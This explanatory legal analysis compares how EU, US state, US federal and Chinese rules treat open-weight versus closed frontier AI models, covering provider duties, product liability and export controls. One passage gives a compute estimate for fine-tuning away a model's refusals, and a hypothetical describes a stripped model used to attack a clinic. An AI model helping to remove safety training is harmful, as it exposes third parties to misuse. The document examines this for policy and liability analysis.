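The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Offering a model for download or through an API counts as putting it on the market, and the provider may be based anywhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

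| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
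| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the lighter duties, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely, and must not charge for the model. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails this test, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. Mistral's licence for Large 4 has a similar problem.

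The relief also does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", meaning one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, but it must meet the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission agrees.

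A frontier model meets this description almost by definition, so the exemption mainly helps developers of weaker models. A company that releases a frontier model's weights must test the model against attack and reduce its risks, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their closed models. The company must also secure the model against theft, though this duty matters only until it releases the weights.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act sets no level of danger above which a developer must keep its weights private.

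### When a modifier becomes a provider

A site that only stores somebody else's weights does not fit the definition of a provider, but a company that modifies the model might. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original.

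A modifier often doesn't know how much computing the original model took. In that case, the computing used for the modification is compared with a third of the threshold that the Commission uses to classify models. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives this as a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original had systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

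Removing safeguards takes far less computation than these limits. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens of examples to remove its refusals would then take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷, or 6 × 10¹⁸, operations, which is less than a millionth of the limit. A company that used far more computation to teach the same model Finnish would come much closer to becoming a provider, without making the model more dangerous.

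The Commission could still argue that a company that removes safeguards has significantly changed the systemic risk, since the computing test is only a presumption. But in its FAQ, the Commission describes the test as the specific case in which a modifier becomes a provider, and calls such cases exceptional. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

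### The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not entitle victims to compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, entitles them to compensation for some injuries. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, remain under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

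The new rules treat software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely, and the court presumes it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. An "as is" licence that disclaims all responsibility is no defence against her claim.

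The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer or university that posts a model without charge will usually be exempt. The Directive does cover what businesses give away, so a free download does not by itself exempt a company. A company that publishes weights so that it can rent out servers to run them, as Amazon does, is probably acting commercially. However, heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that the scope of the exemption is still disputed.

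It is also unclear whether weights on their own are software. The Directive's introduction includes AI systems but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". Weights do nothing until a program runs them, which makes them rather like source code. But they determine how the finished system behaves, and a court might think that more important. The rules are too new for any court to have decided the question.

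Control matters here as it does in the moral argument, but with a different result, because giving up control may reduce a developer's liability. A developer that hosts its model can be liable for a defect that appears after launch, such as one caused by a bad update or the lack of a necessary one. A developer that has published its weights can more easily show that a later defect was beyond its control. A claimant could reply that, under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control over modifications it consents to, and that an open licence gives consent in advance. Courts will have to decide whether such general permission counts as consent.

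### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it uses those assessments to decide whether to release a model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

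By the time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. Smaller developers of models above the computing threshold must publish a simpler report. SB 53 makes no exception for open models, and its definition of deployment covers letting other people modify or copy a model. It requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't forbid them to release the weights.

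The law makes a limited allowance for marginal risk. It excludes the danger from information in a model's answers if people can already get substantially similar information from public sources other than AI models. A developer could therefore disregard a textbook fact about viruses, but not practical help that is otherwise available only from another model.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the law gives victims no new right to sue.

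New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows SB 53 and, like that law, treats open and closed models the same. Large developers must publish their safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure instead.

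Congress may override both laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would displace some state AI laws, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that the draft would help maintainers of open-source software get controlled access to frontier models so they could repair flaws. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

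### The June 2026 export order

The US government's strongest intervention in a release so far targeted two closed models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, as Khawam explains. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Next Web called the order the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

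Anthropic usually stresses the danger of release, but it objected to the order on grounds of marginal risk. It said the order was disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried officials. It also warned that the officials' reasoning could stop every frontier developer from releasing new models.

The shutdown ended after nearly three weeks without settling whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A foreign customer who sends a question to an American server receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. If the government can treat this use as an export, it can control closed models after release in a way it cannot control published weights.

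### Federal testing and the open-source bill

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies let the government examine powerful new models before release. Officials finished the programme's framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Reports that the White House framework for testing AI models leaves out Chinese open models are credible but unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said White House officials told American AI companies this at a private meeting on 4 August. The article refers in some places to Chinese open models and in others to open models generally, so it is unclear whether the framework also leaves out American ones. The White House had still not published the framework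 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check its scope.

The exemption matters less than it seems, because the programme is voluntary and Chinese companies were unlikely to hand their models to American officials. But it suggests the government was not ready to treat open and closed models alike. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

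Congress is also considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026) lists as H.R. 10152. The bill passed the subcommittee on 1 September 2026 and moved to the full committee, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). To become law, it still needs the approval of the full House, the Senate and normally the president.

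The bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and to publish assessments of open models from countries it regards as adversaries. The assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons. As Evans's office describes it, the bill would place no new duty on developers before release.

### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, which tracks cyberattacks in the Asia-Pacific region, told them that the Chinese government increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets.

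The second part could affect open release much more than the first. A company can try to remove a model's offensive skills before publishing it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it cannot keep published weights inside China. If officials strictly applied export limits to a "world-leading" model, its developer would probably have to keep the weights private. The proposal could therefore end open release of China's most advanced models without mentioning open release, though much depends on the final wording and on how often officials grant permission.

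### A crime committed with a modified model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model in 2027. A second company removes the model's refusals and offers the altered version for download. A man uses it to break into a clinic's network and demand a ransom. The clinic loses money, and a patient is injured because a machine stops working.

The attacker is guilty of crimes and owes compensation to the clinic and the patient. But he may be abroad, penniless or impossible to find, so they will look for someone else who can pay.

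In a negligence claim, the patient would usually have to show that a company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. Courts are often reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from criminals. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no such duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court found the link between manufacturer and victim too remote, since each gun passed through distributors, shops and often several owners. The patient could reply that the developer could have prevented every download by deciding not to release the model. Under American law, a defendant can also be negligent when its conduct was careless because of the risk that someone would commit such a crime.

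The patient's case against the developer would be much stronger if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could carry out such attacks with its refusals removed. Even then, causation would be difficult to prove. The developer would say that the attacker could have used GLM-5.3 instead, and the court would have to consider the model's marginal risk. If the attacker ran the model on his own computer, the patient might not even be able to prove which model he used.

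The second company is easier to hold liable because it deliberately removed a protection and supplied the resulting model. It could argue that security researchers need such models, which would be more convincing if it had checked who was getting the model. If it had advertised the model to extortionists, it might also be liable for helping with the crime.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the patient could claim for her injury, but the clinic could not claim for its losses because the Directive protects only natural persons. The patient's main difficulty would be showing a defect. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse, but the Directive's examples are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, not extortion. A third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, and the Directive's example is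 a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product. Here the attacker exploited a weakness in the clinic's network and used the model as a tool, so the patient would first have to persuade the court that a model with removable safeguards is itself defective.

The second company would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the model and supplied it commercially. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it increases the danger and the original manufacturer did not foresee the change in its risk assessment. A careful developer will have foreseen that people would remove the refusals, so the second company could argue that it was not a manufacturer.

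| Party | Negligence | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Possible, especially if it ignored its own tests, but causation is hard to prove | Uncertain: the weights must be a commercial product and the removable safeguards a defect |
| Company that removed the safeguards | More likely, particularly if it encouraged misuse | Possible if the change was substantial and the supply commercial |
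| Hosting site | Most plausible if it ignored a specific warning | Unlikely if it only stored the files |
| Attacker | Liable for a deliberate wrong | Not a manufacturer |

No court appears to have decided whether a developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for a crime someone else commits with the model. The nearest American rulings concern hosted services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed over a chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The ruling was preliminary and concerned harm to a user of a service its developer controlled.

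The law deals with accidents more easily. If the second company had built a medical assistant and weakened its safety training by mistake, a patient harmed by its advice would have an ordinary claim against that company. According to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), open models almost always come without warranties, so business customers turn to the vendor when a product fails. In the EU, the original developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component that it had supplied commercially.

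### Why controls work poorly after publication

An export control requires someone to get permission before handing something over, so it does little once anyone can pass on a copy. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

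A government could require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, but according to an analysis in Just Security, this would destroy open access and do little to prevent misuse at home. Another Just Security article argues that stopping American open releases would push users towards Chinese models. As Amodei pointed out, attackers would ignore bans on using foreign models.

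Recalls are no more effective once a model's weights are public. The AI Act empowers the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that hosts its model can comply within minutes, but one that has published the weights can delete only its own copy. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing governance systems were not equipped for this problem, and the Act's enforcement powers have not solved the problem.

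Governments can still put pressure on the companies that host models. According to Lawfare, one idea in Washington was to make them liable for hosting Chinese models. Large hosts are easy to identify and have money to lose, so they would probably comply, and casual users would find dangerous models harder to run. This would barely affect a group with its own processors, so rules about release can stop such a group only if they take effect before publication.

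### What a legal duty adds to a moral one

A developer with a moral duty to test its model may still decide that testing costs too much if its rivals don't test. A legal duty applies to those rivals too, at least where the law reaches them, so a company loses less by being careful. A legal duty also lets outsiders demand evidence, so they don't have to rely on the company's own account of how careful it was. The Commission can ask for a provider's technical documentation, and a claimant under the new Directive can ask a court to order disclosure.

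The law can also require a developer to compensate victims. This possibility gives the developer a financial reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. But liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the release, which is often impossible when people use published weights privately. For the gravest risks, no company could pay for the damage, so duties before release matter more than compensation afterwards.

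Legal duties also need clear boundaries, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training, and they can use distillation to transfer capability from a stronger model. Under SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls below the threshold even if its developer's own tests show that it could help someone start an epidemic.
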